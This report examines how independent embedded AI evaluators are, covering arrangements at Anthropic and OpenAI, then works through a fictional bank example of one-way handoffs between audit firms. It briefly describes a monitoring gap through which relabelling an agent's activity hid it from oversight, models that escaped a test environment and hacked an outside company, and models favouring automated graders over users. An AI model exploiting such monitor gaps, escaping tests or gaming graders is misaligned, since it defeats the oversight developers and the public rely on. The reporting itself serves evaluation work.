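Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model over a remote connection before its release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such tests reveal little about how a company uses and controls its models internally. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sent one employee to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for three weeks. The employee attacked the software that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found that it watched only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's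 coding assistant. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from monitoring. As with the hospital group's ten unlisted AI systems, checking the monitored activity could not have revealed the gap.

In July and August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting evaluators continuously, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too.

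A company also has more ways to influence an evaluator who works inside it. It decides which systems the evaluator may open and which staff the evaluator may talk to, and it can choose not to invite the evaluator back.

### Two standards for independence

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

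The word "other" matters, because it allows a company to pay for the evaluation itself.

Brundage and colleagues had made more detailed recommendations that January in *Frontier AI Auditing*, including public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, limits on the non-audit services an auditor may sell, and a ban on lead auditors holding equity in the company they audit. The recommendations allow disclosed exceptions where expertise is scarce.

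The letter's conditions apply to organisations, so an evaluator could meet them even if its lead assessor owned shares in the AI company. The equity rule would cover that case. The letter is clearer than a register about commercial ties, since a register records them but doesn't by itself end them.

### Accenture sells Claude and evaluates it

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator under the new commitment on the day the letter appeared. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought earlier in the year, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It will evaluate models, red-team them (attack them to expose flaws), test their safeguards, and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years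 to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and plans to try different arrangements until those exist.

Accenture and Anthropic were already close business partners. In March 2024, Accenture (2024) announced that more than 1,400 of its engineers would train as specialists in using Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a much larger deal, which created an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude, and made Claude Code available to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. CIO&Leader reported in *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Multi-Year Partnership to Drive Enterprise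 AI Innovation* that the companies also planned to develop products together for banks, drug companies, healthcare and government. The products they have launched include Cyber.AI, a security platform that Accenture advertises on its website. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code.

Accenture buys Claude, helps other companies adopt it, builds products on it and will evaluate it. If its consultants were selling a hospital group a triage assistant built on Claude, and Faculty found that Claude sometimes hides its mistakes, a frank report could cost Accenture that sale and perhaps similar sales to hundreds of other clients.

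Two common conflict tests would miss this. One measures the share of a firm's fees that comes from the client it audits. If Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on fees to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, far below 10% of the fees of a firm that size, though it could be a large share of Faculty's. The other test covers advisory work that the auditor sells to the client, but Accenture mostly sells services *with* Anthropic, to other companies. The US ban on direct business relationships between auditors and their clients targets this kind of tie, and the Accenture Anthropic Business Group looks much like EY's alliance with PeopleSoft.

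There is also an advocacy threat. On its page about the partnership, Accenture promises clients full-scale deployment "with less risk", while Faculty will help judge how risky the underlying models are. The self-review threat seems smaller because Accenture didn't build Claude, but it would grow if Faculty advised Anthropic on fixing a safeguard and then tested the fix.

Accenture clearly fails the letter's condition on other commercial business. Anthropic could answer that Faculty is a specialist unit with its own staff, but that defence depends on a firewall between Faculty and the consultants who sell Claude. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Asianet Newsable and the French technology site Clubic describe the arrangement without mentioning a firewall. Accenture may have one or be setting one up, since Anthropic wrote that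 many details were still being worked out.

A useful firewall would have to cover staff, pay and supervision as well as files. Faculty's staff may see unreleased models, and knowing about those models would help consultants plan products for clients. Accenture also has a partnership with OpenAI, announced a few days before the Anthropic deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Faculty's managers shouldn't earn more when Accenture sells more Claude projects, and the executives who run the Anthropic business shouldn't supervise those managers. Even then, somebody at the top of Accenture would be responsible for both Faculty and the Anthropic business. Accenture could easily publish a summary of its firewall and pay for a yearly audit of compliance, as Joint Commission does.

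Anthropic justifies combining the roles by saying that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. This knowledge is useful, because a model that behaves well in a laboratory may behave differently when a bank connects it to its payment system. But Faculty could learn most of this by interviewing companies that use Claude, without belonging to a firm that profits when they buy it.

Scale is a better argument. The companies' planned $2 billion is about 28 times the $71 million in commitments that METR reported raising over six months. If evaluating advanced AI requires thousands of skilled people, donations may not pay for them, and the large consultancies already know how to hire and manage that many.

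The arrangement is not exclusive. Anthropic will use other evaluators, and Accenture will evaluate other AI developers. Working for several developers might make Accenture less inclined to favour one of them, but it would still have an interest in the success of AI products generally, because it also sells help with them.

### METR's team at Anthropic

METR takes no payment from Anthropic. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details when there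 is a strong enough reason.

METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. These terms protect against intimidation better than a promise of impartiality would, because an unhappy client can't block the report.

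The six work behind an information barrier, so METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. METR lists several such projects, including reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March, May, October and November 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

The barrier seems designed mainly to protect Anthropic's secrets, and it does little about self-review. On 20 October METR published its review of the August risk report's section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If the embedded team later discovered that Anthropic had left an important incident out of that section, its report might contradict METR's review. The barrier wouldn't help, because the embedded team can read METR's published reviews.

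This conflict is still much weaker than Accenture's because METR sells nothing to Anthropic. A mistaken review would embarrass METR somewhat but would not reduce its revenue. METR's published barrier therefore does not need to be as strong as Accenture's would.

The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic describes the complaint more broadly, as one about links between Anthropic and the AI safety movement from which METR emerged. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

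That reply addresses money from companies, but Sacks complained about investors and staff. An investor who is not an executive could hold a large stake in Anthropic and also donate to METR. METR may well have rules about this, and a public register of donors and their holdings in AI companies would settle the matter. Shared beliefs are harder to assess. Someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic may trust Anthropic because its founders agree, or judge it more harshly for building the technology anyway.

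METR also receives non-cash benefits. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report for the Associated Press that METR is funded by donations and refuses compensation, but that AI companies have given it model access and tokens, the units they use to charge for model use. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator needs access to the model it is evaluating, but free access for general engineering also saves METR money, and a company could withdraw that access. The sums are probably modest, but they should appear in a register.

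One report gives some evidence of how METR handles awkward findings. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, less than two months after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the study was separate from the embedded team's work and that METR reached its conclusions completely independently (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the report doesn't show what would happen if METR and Anthropic seriously disagreed.

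McCandlish said "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and make the risks worse. He may be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these redactions, so readers can't easily separate its safety reasons from its business ones.

### Three tiers of access

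Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. CNA and Clubic describe the three tiers that it is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Whatever Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
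| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has first-tier access, which it is using to check the part of the August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Accenture's arrangement is at an early stage and gives it more limited access and publication rights than METR has.

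Requiring company approval to publish can mislead the public even if every published report is honest. If ten evaluators each completed a narrow review and Anthropic approved only the seven favourable ones, readers would see no bad news. Anthropic hasn't been accused of doing this. A list of every review it commissions, with the dates and purpose of each, would make missing reports easy to notice. Charnock and colleagues include such a list among their options for disclosure, though they recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter.

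Promotion between tiers could also work as a reward. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once its current review is finished. New evaluators start at a low tier so that Anthropic can check whether they have the necessary skills and keep secrets, which is a reasonable precaution. But Anthropic decides who is promoted, so an ambitious evaluator may expect a harsh review to count against it. The researchers' letter covers any "reward contingent on the evaluator's findings", and access is probably the reward evaluators want most. Anthropic could avoid this problem by setting the criteria for promotion in advance and letting somebody else decide who meets them.

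The tiers don't rank evaluators by independence. If Faculty proved skilled and discreet, it could presumably reach the top tier while Accenture continued to sell Claude.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. The four organisations do quite different work and have different ties to OpenAI.

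Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers. In a pilot, a team of six will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming and whether OpenAI would notice it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the pilot builds on earlier joint work, which stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. Apollo also assessed a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July.

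Joint research isn't commercial business, so the letter seems to allow it, but it can still create a self-review threat. OpenAI will show Apollo its records of training interventions, and if some of them came from the joint studies, Apollo will be judging methods it helped to refine. Some of the joint findings were unflattering, though, including that models increasingly favoured the preferences of their automated graders over users' instructions as training went on. Apollo also promotes a product called Watcher on its website, and its position would change if OpenAI became a significant customer.

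METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. A second planned assessment will cover OpenAI's monitoring, which METR and Redwood Research already spent three weeks attacking. They published the results in October. Testing whether OpenAI fixed the flaws they found is ordinary follow-up, provided METR only reported the flaws and didn't design the repairs.

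The nonprofit Transluce has published the clearest terms. In a six-week pilot starting in early December, it will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI will pay for computing and supply devices and a workspace. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or refused. OpenAI can request redactions, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

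OpenAI also approves the staff whom Transluce sends and may screen them for conflicts of interest. It has a good reason to keep out somebody who might leak secrets to a competitor, but the same power would let it exclude a difficult assessor. An outside body could check for conflicts with less room for abuse. The two organisations intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still wants OpenAI's agreement on the next assessment.

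Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works. Goodfire's researchers will use its own platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience", although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

Helping a company debug its training is advisory work. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI has good reason to want such help, and it may make the models safer. But calling Goodfire an assessor, alongside METR, encourages the public to read its reports as independent verification. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.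 The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its owners might still hope for a better offer, which would give them a reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

The two standards give different results for some of the arrangements:

| Arrangement | Researchers' letter | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Fails, because of Accenture's other business with Anthropic | Joint sales continue during the evaluation, so there is no cooling-off |
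| METR at Anthropic and OpenAI | Meets it, if free access never depends on findings | Free model use and relevant donors belong in a register |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Meets it, unless OpenAI buys much else from Apollo | Joint research belongs in a register and may justify a gap before related assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Meets it, if the follow-up doesn't depend on findings | OpenAI's support and the planned follow-up belong in a register |
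| Goodfire at OpenAI | Doubtful, since debugging looks like other business | Debugging is a non-audit service, so a strict limit would exclude Goodfire |

An assessor can meet both standards and still see too little to reach a sound conclusion. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that OpenAI's assessors have narrow scopes, that none can read internal Slack messages, and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

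OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, who can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. An employee who knows about a hidden problem may be unwilling to describe it if OpenAI has to be told about the conversation, just as a nurse might not mention an unofficial AI tool with her manager in the room.

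### Keeping a permanent team independent

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. The main difference is that a government employs the examiners, so a bank can't choose them, pay them or end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings. Charnock and colleagues also cite US nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each site.

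They recommend that embedded teams stay continuously, because AI companies change their internal systems too often for an occasional visit to give much assurance. A permanent team also doesn't need a new invitation after every report. However, working alongside the people it assesses for years increases the familiarity threat. Their suggested remedies include rotating evaluators between reviews, disclosing conflicts, and making evaluators wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors.

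Each has a drawback. A replacement needs time to learn the company's systems, and the most qualified people might refuse a job that shuts them out of the best-paid employers in their field. Charnock and colleagues also think that excluding everyone with past connections to an AI company would be impractical because so few people have the expertise, so they give the most weight to disclosing and managing conflicts. That is sensible for someone who worked at Anthropic three years ago, but the shortage of experts is a weaker reason to accept current business between organisations. They also say evaluators should, at a minimum, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess.

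Where an evaluator has too few people to rotate, they suggest that colleagues who aren't embedded should periodically review the team's findings. METR's information barrier makes this difficult because it excludes researchers working with Anthropic on other projects, who are the most likely to understand Anthropic's systems well enough to be useful reviewers. METR could clear one or two people who are neither embedded nor working on those projects, or bring in a reviewer from another organisation under the same confidentiality terms.

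A ban on equity will also become harder to enforce as AI companies go public. Chan and Huamani reported that in early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evaluators or their spouses could then hold its shares through an ordinary savings account. An embedded team would also know about incidents and unreleased models before investors did, so its members would need to avoid competitors' shares too. EY checks only a sample of its staff's investments each year, but a six-person team could check everyone's.

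## The one-way handoff, worked through an example

METR's information barrier at Anthropic keeps one team's work from colleagues in the same organisation. A one-way handoff puts a similar barrier between firms. The firm that made an AI inventory gives it to the verifier with the evidence behind each entry, and nothing that could shape or reveal the verdict goes back. The verifier receives only the facts it needs, so it doesn't start from the first firm's opinions.

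Forensic laboratories have long used restrictions like these, mostly to control what information reaches the person making a judgment. Clinical trials have too, but mostly to control what that person may tell others.

### What a fingerprint examiner should not know

A fingerprint examiner decides whether a mark from a crime scene came from a particular suspect. The suspect's criminal history is irrelevant to that comparison, but Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that more than 40% of requests to examiners mention it.

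Irrelevant information of this kind can change an expert's answer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. Researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, and the examiners changed 17% of their earlier answers. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines, according to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025).

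The research on second opinions is closer to AI verification. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases, and a colleague often checks the result. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite the only study of how such checks work in practice. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. Because the study used real cases, in which nobody knew the true answer, it couldn't show that the uninformed checkers were right more often. But it suggests that agreement from an informed checker is weak evidence.

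The Houston Forensic Science Center hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second in some firearms cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 such checks and resolved all eight by discussion. Dror describes a 2024 case in which an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling jurors that a second examiner had verified a result, because the verifier had known the first examiner's conclusion.

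Some laboratories use a case manager, who reads the whole file and passes each examiner only what the test needs. A Dutch fingerprint unit described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) does something similar. One examiner knows the context of the case, assesses the quality of the mark and decides how thoroughly to search for a match. The database shows little more than a case number, a mark number and the unit that entered the mark. Examiners also don't handle marks from their own region.

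*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) presents a statistical model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The model is a response to critics who have long argued that context makes examiners more accurate. Dror adds that even if context did help, the jury would count the same evidence twice. If a DNA analyst relies on an eyewitness's account, the jury hears that account once directly and again as part of the DNA result. Similarly, if a verifier relies on another firm's "low risk" rating, a regulator would believe that two firms had reached the same view separately.

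### What a drug company should not know

In many clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results during the trial and advises the company whether to continue. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends that members have no ongoing financial relationship with the company or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for this work. It also advises against choosing people known to have strong views on the treatment.

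The company may attend the committee's open sessions, which cover matters such as recruitment and missing data. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the figures attend the closed session, where they compare patients who received the drug with those who didn't. That statistician has no role in changing the trial. Afterwards, the committee can send the company a report of just one sentence, recommending that the trial continue as designed.

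A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows why the reports are so short. Its maker, Orexigen, was testing whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events. After a quarter of the planned events had occurred, the placebo group had suffered 59 and the drug group 35. The lead investigator, quoted in BioSpace's *Orexigen’s Failure to Keep a Lid on it*, said the committee released these figures to a small team at Orexigen for a regulatory filing. Orexigen then shared them with over 100 people inside and outside the company (NEJM, 2015). The FDA lost confidence in the trial and required a new one, according to Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*.

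In March 2015 Orexigen also published the early figures in a patent filing, but they turned out to be misleading. *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities* gives the totals at the halfway point as 102 events for placebo and 90 for the drug, so the drug group had more events than the placebo group between the two analyses, 55 against 43.

Keeping the statistician separate costs money. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, calls this separation controversial but says it provides important protection. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* (2022) notes that experienced statisticians are scarce, and that some researchers would let the company's own staff do the analysis if those staff had no part in changing the trial.

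### Clearing the verifier

Kalkar and colleagues propose several parts of a one-way handoff for AI. The verifier would record its plan before testing begins and log its requests for further information. If a check uses confidential material from both a system's developer and its user, each would receive only the findings about its own part. The example below combines these ideas with the forensic and clinical-trial rules. The bank, the firms and all the figures are fictional.

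A bank hires firm A to list its AI systems and firm B to advise on controls over them. In February 2027 the bank asks for bids to verify both the list and the controls. Each bidder fills in a conflict record, which the bank's audit committee reviews. The bank's AI managers, who hired A and B, have no vote.

Clinical trials already use records of this kind. In *Effects of midazolam on postoperative delirium in elderly patients undergoing spinal surgery* (2026), members of the monitoring committee sign a disclosure form before the trial enrols patients. They may not have collaborated with the research team in the past three years, and a member who fails to report a new conflict within 48 hours loses the seat. The bank borrows both time limits for firm C's record:

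| Field | Firm C's entry | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and affiliates | None shared with A or B | Exclude a firm that shares an owner with A or B | Clear |
| Work on the bank's inventory | None | Exclude the firm while the bank uses that inventory | Clear |
| Other work for the bank in the past three years, with copies of what the firm delivered | Fraud-awareness course for branch staff, 2025 | Exclude the firm if the work concerned AI or its controls; otherwise the committee decides | Cleared |
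| Share of fees from the bank, A and B | Bank 4%, others none | Committee review above 10% | Clear |
| Payment terms | Fixed fee | Exclude the firm if the fee depends on the result | Clear |
| Referral deals and shared tools | Same discovery software as A | End referral deals; search with different tools | Cleared on that condition |
| Staff | One assessor left A in May 2025 | Exclude the person for three years | Off the team until May 2028 |
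| New ties during the job | None so far | Report within 48 hours; pause the work until the committee decides | Open |

Another bidder, firm D, fails on the first row because its parent company also owns B. The committee has no discretion there, and D can't offer a firewall instead.

The record should include copies of the work itself, unlike the audit firms' databases of client names, because a contract can misdescribe the work, as PwC's did.

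### What goes into the file

Firm A finishes its inventory on 1 March and splits it into two files. The open file has one row for each system, listing its name, owner at the bank, version and source of evidence, such as an invoice number or a network log. The sealed file holds A's risk ratings, descriptions of each system's purpose, and working notes.

A dates and signs both files and computes a hash of each, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one version number in the file changes. A sends the hashes directly to C. The bank delivers the files, and C recalculates the hashes to check that nobody has altered the files on the way, for example by deleting a row. This takes little work, but it protects the list only from the moment A signs it. If the bank persuaded A to leave out a system in February, the hashes would still match.

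The handoff to C leaves out B's advice, the fees that A and B earned, and any result the bank has promised its regulator. It includes the monitoring policy that B drafted, because the bank has adopted the policy and C must test it. The bank gives C the policy without the memo in which B argues that it is good enough.

A coordinator at C, who won't judge any of the systems, receives the files and removes stray clues. If A had sorted the rows by risk, for example, the order would reveal the ratings, so she sorts them alphabetically. Small clues still get through. Houston's quality staff slip fake cases into the laboratory's normal work, and Hundl and colleagues report that analysts spotted 51 of 901, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat. The Houston programme needs at least two full-time staff. The bank's coordinator needs about five days, which costs $6,000 at $1,200 a day.

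C's assessors don't see A's list at first. They search the bank's purchasing and network records themselves, then sign and hash their own list before the coordinator releases A's open file. They also ask each system's owner what the system does and write down their own risk rating before they open the sealed file. Dror likewise recommends that fingerprint examiners document the mark from the crime scene before they see the suspect's print.

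### Questions and findings

C may still ask A questions, such as which invoice supports row 57 or whether "Version 4" refers to the model or to the software around it. C is not allowed to ask whether A agrees that row 57 is high risk, and A is not allowed to ask what C found about it. All questions and answers go through the coordinator in writing, and she keeps the log.

If C asks even purely factual questions about nine credit-scoring systems in a row, A can guess where the trouble is. C therefore sends its questions in batches that include systems it has no doubts about, which wastes a little of A's time.

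While the work continues, C tells the bank only whether it is on schedule. It then sends a draft report to the audit committee and nothing to A or B. The committee can propose corrections to factual errors, and C logs which ones it accepts or rejects. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct errors, as long as this doesn't give them undue influence on the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved disputes visible in the record and send the full report to the body that oversees verifiers, which would make it harder for the bank to hide an unfavorable report.

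C makes one exception to the silence. If C finds that a fraud tool is wrongly blocking customers' pension payments, it tells the committee the same day and records that it did so.

### How many systems did firm A miss?

A's inventory contains 120 systems. C's search found 50, of which 40 are also on A's list. C can estimate how many AI systems the bank has with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake.

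C found its 50 systems without looking at A's list, so they serve as a rough test of that list. A had found 40 of them, or 80%. If A found 80% of all the bank's systems, and that 80% comes to 120, the total is 150. The general formula is

estimated total = (systems on A's list × systems on C's list) / systems on both lists

which gives 120 × 50 / 40 = 150. About 30 systems are therefore missing from A's list. C has found ten of those, which leaves about 20 that neither firm has found.

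The result is only an estimate. By the usual approximation, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 133 to 166 because of chance alone. Careless matching also distorts the estimate. If four of C's ten "new" systems were on A's list all along under a supplier's name, the lists would share 44 systems and the estimate would fall to about 136. C therefore has to check every apparent mismatch by hand.

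### Why 150 is probably too low

The formula assumes that C is no more likely to find a system that A found than one that A missed. This is rarely true of AI systems. Software with its own contract is easier to find than a free transcription tool in somebody's browser, whoever is looking. The two lists therefore share more systems than they would by chance, which makes A look more thorough than it was and the estimate too low.

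Suppose the bank really has 225 systems. It bought 100 of them through its purchasing department, and staff adopted the other 125 themselves. Both firms are much better at finding the first kind:

| | In use | A found | C found | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought centrally | 100 | 95 | 40 | 38 | 95 × 40 / 38 = 100 |
| Adopted by staff | 125 | 25 | 10 | 2 | 25 × 10 / 2 = 125 |
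| All systems | 225 | 120 | 50 | 40 | 120 × 50 / 40 = 150 |

The bottom row has the same figures that C saw, but A has missed 105 systems, not 30. Estimating each kind separately gives the right answer here. In practice the second estimate would be very unreliable because it depends on only two matches. One more match would lower it to 83, and one fewer would raise it to 250.

Separate estimates also can't reveal systems that neither firm could have found. If staff paste customer letters into a chatbot on their own phones, no purchasing or network record will show it, and the formula will give the same answer whether ten people do this or 1,000. C can add a third source that misses different systems, such as an anonymous staff survey or expense claims. A survey takes C ten days and costs the bank $12,000.

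The estimate would also be wrong, this time far too high, if the bank sent C only to the departments that A had skipped, because the lists would hardly overlap. C therefore has to choose for itself where to search. In its report, C should give 150 as a likely minimum, list the ten systems that it found and A didn't, and name the sources that it didn't search.

### Where the handoff can fail

*Common owners.* The conflict record would show a parent company that owned both A and C. An investment fund with 30% of each is easier to miss because it may control neither on paper, but it would still lose money if C embarrassed A. The record should therefore list every shareholder with 5% or more and everyone with a board seat. Checking this takes a few hours. The bigger drawback is having fewer firms to choose from, since a fund that invests in AI assurance may well own parts of several.

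Suppliers can create a similar link. In *The BRAIN TRIAL* (2009), a study of a drug for head injuries, the company paying for the trial got the code showing which patients had received the drug. The firm that packed the drug supplied the code, and the company ran three analyses of its own. If C used the same discovery software as A, the vendor's support staff might know what both firms had searched. The condition in C's record avoids this but means paying for a second software licence.

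The bank's AI managers work with A every week, and one of them could tell A that C had searched the network logs. That would do little harm this year, since A has already signed its list. But next year A would search the same logs and find everything C was going to find. All of C's 50 systems would then be on A's list, and the formula would show the list as complete, even though the browser tools were still missing.

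The bank can't keep the findings from A entirely, because A needs to know which systems to add. After the report is final, the bank can give A the names of the missing systems without saying how C found them. Until then, only named members of the audit committee should see the findings. Orexigen agreed to similar rules and broke them, so the bank's contract with C should let C use its report to disclose any leak. These limits delay repairs by a few weeks. C should also change some of its sources each year, and it will need extra days to learn each new set of records.

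*Anchoring on A's categories.* Withholding A's ratings until C has written its own costs little for a short list, but here C has to classify 130 systems from scratch. At half an hour each, that takes about eight days and costs almost $10,000.

Having C rate the system before it opens A's sealed file may not be enough to keep C's judgment independent. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022) asked doctors and other specialists who investigate deaths how people with a single gunshot wound had died. After learning about the circumstances, participants changed conclusions they had based on the autopsy to fit them. An autopsy gives little evidence of whether such a wound was suicide or murder, so the circumstances reasonably count for more there. Some AI systems are just as ambiguous, and for those C could easily move its rating towards A's after opening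 the file. C should keep its ratings from before and after opening the file, and give a written reason for every change.

A also has influence before it rates anything, because it decides what to count as a system. If A counted a fraud tool with six models as one system and C counts it as six, their lists won't match. Both firms need the same definition before either starts, and the bank has to supply it. Even then, if the definition excludes spreadsheets with built-in prediction, both firms will miss them, and the handoff can't correct that.

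The March inventory goes out of date because the bank adds about three AI systems a month, so it is nine systems short by the time C reports in June. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. For the bank, a finding would lapse when the system's version changes. Every quarter, A could send C a signed list of additions and changes with its own hash, leaving the March file untouched as a record of what C originally checked. Reviewing the lists takes C eight days a year and costs $9,600. It also puts A and C in regular contact, so the coordinator has to stay involved.

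The handoff can lose context. The bank's loan-scoring model appears to have no monitoring because another department runs the monitoring under a different name. A recorded this in its notes, but the notes are sealed, so C reports a fault that doesn't exist and the audit committee spends a week correcting the draft.

The FDA describes the same tension in clinical trials, where a rigid definition of independence can rule out the researchers who know most about the subject. It addresses this by letting informed people speak to the committee on limited topics. C could do the same by holding one recorded meeting with A after writing its findings and before sending the draft. A would explain where evidence might be. C would not tell A its conclusions, though some of its questions would reveal them. The meeting would take each firm a day.

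The bank should also keep A's sealed file for as long as anyone relies on C's report, with the full name of whoever made each entry. *Humanitarian action in academic institutions* (2022) describes a re-examination of unidentified remains that found files with no county or year of discovery, or with only the initials of an analyst whom nobody could identify. Much of the context had disappeared as the files passed from one person to the next.
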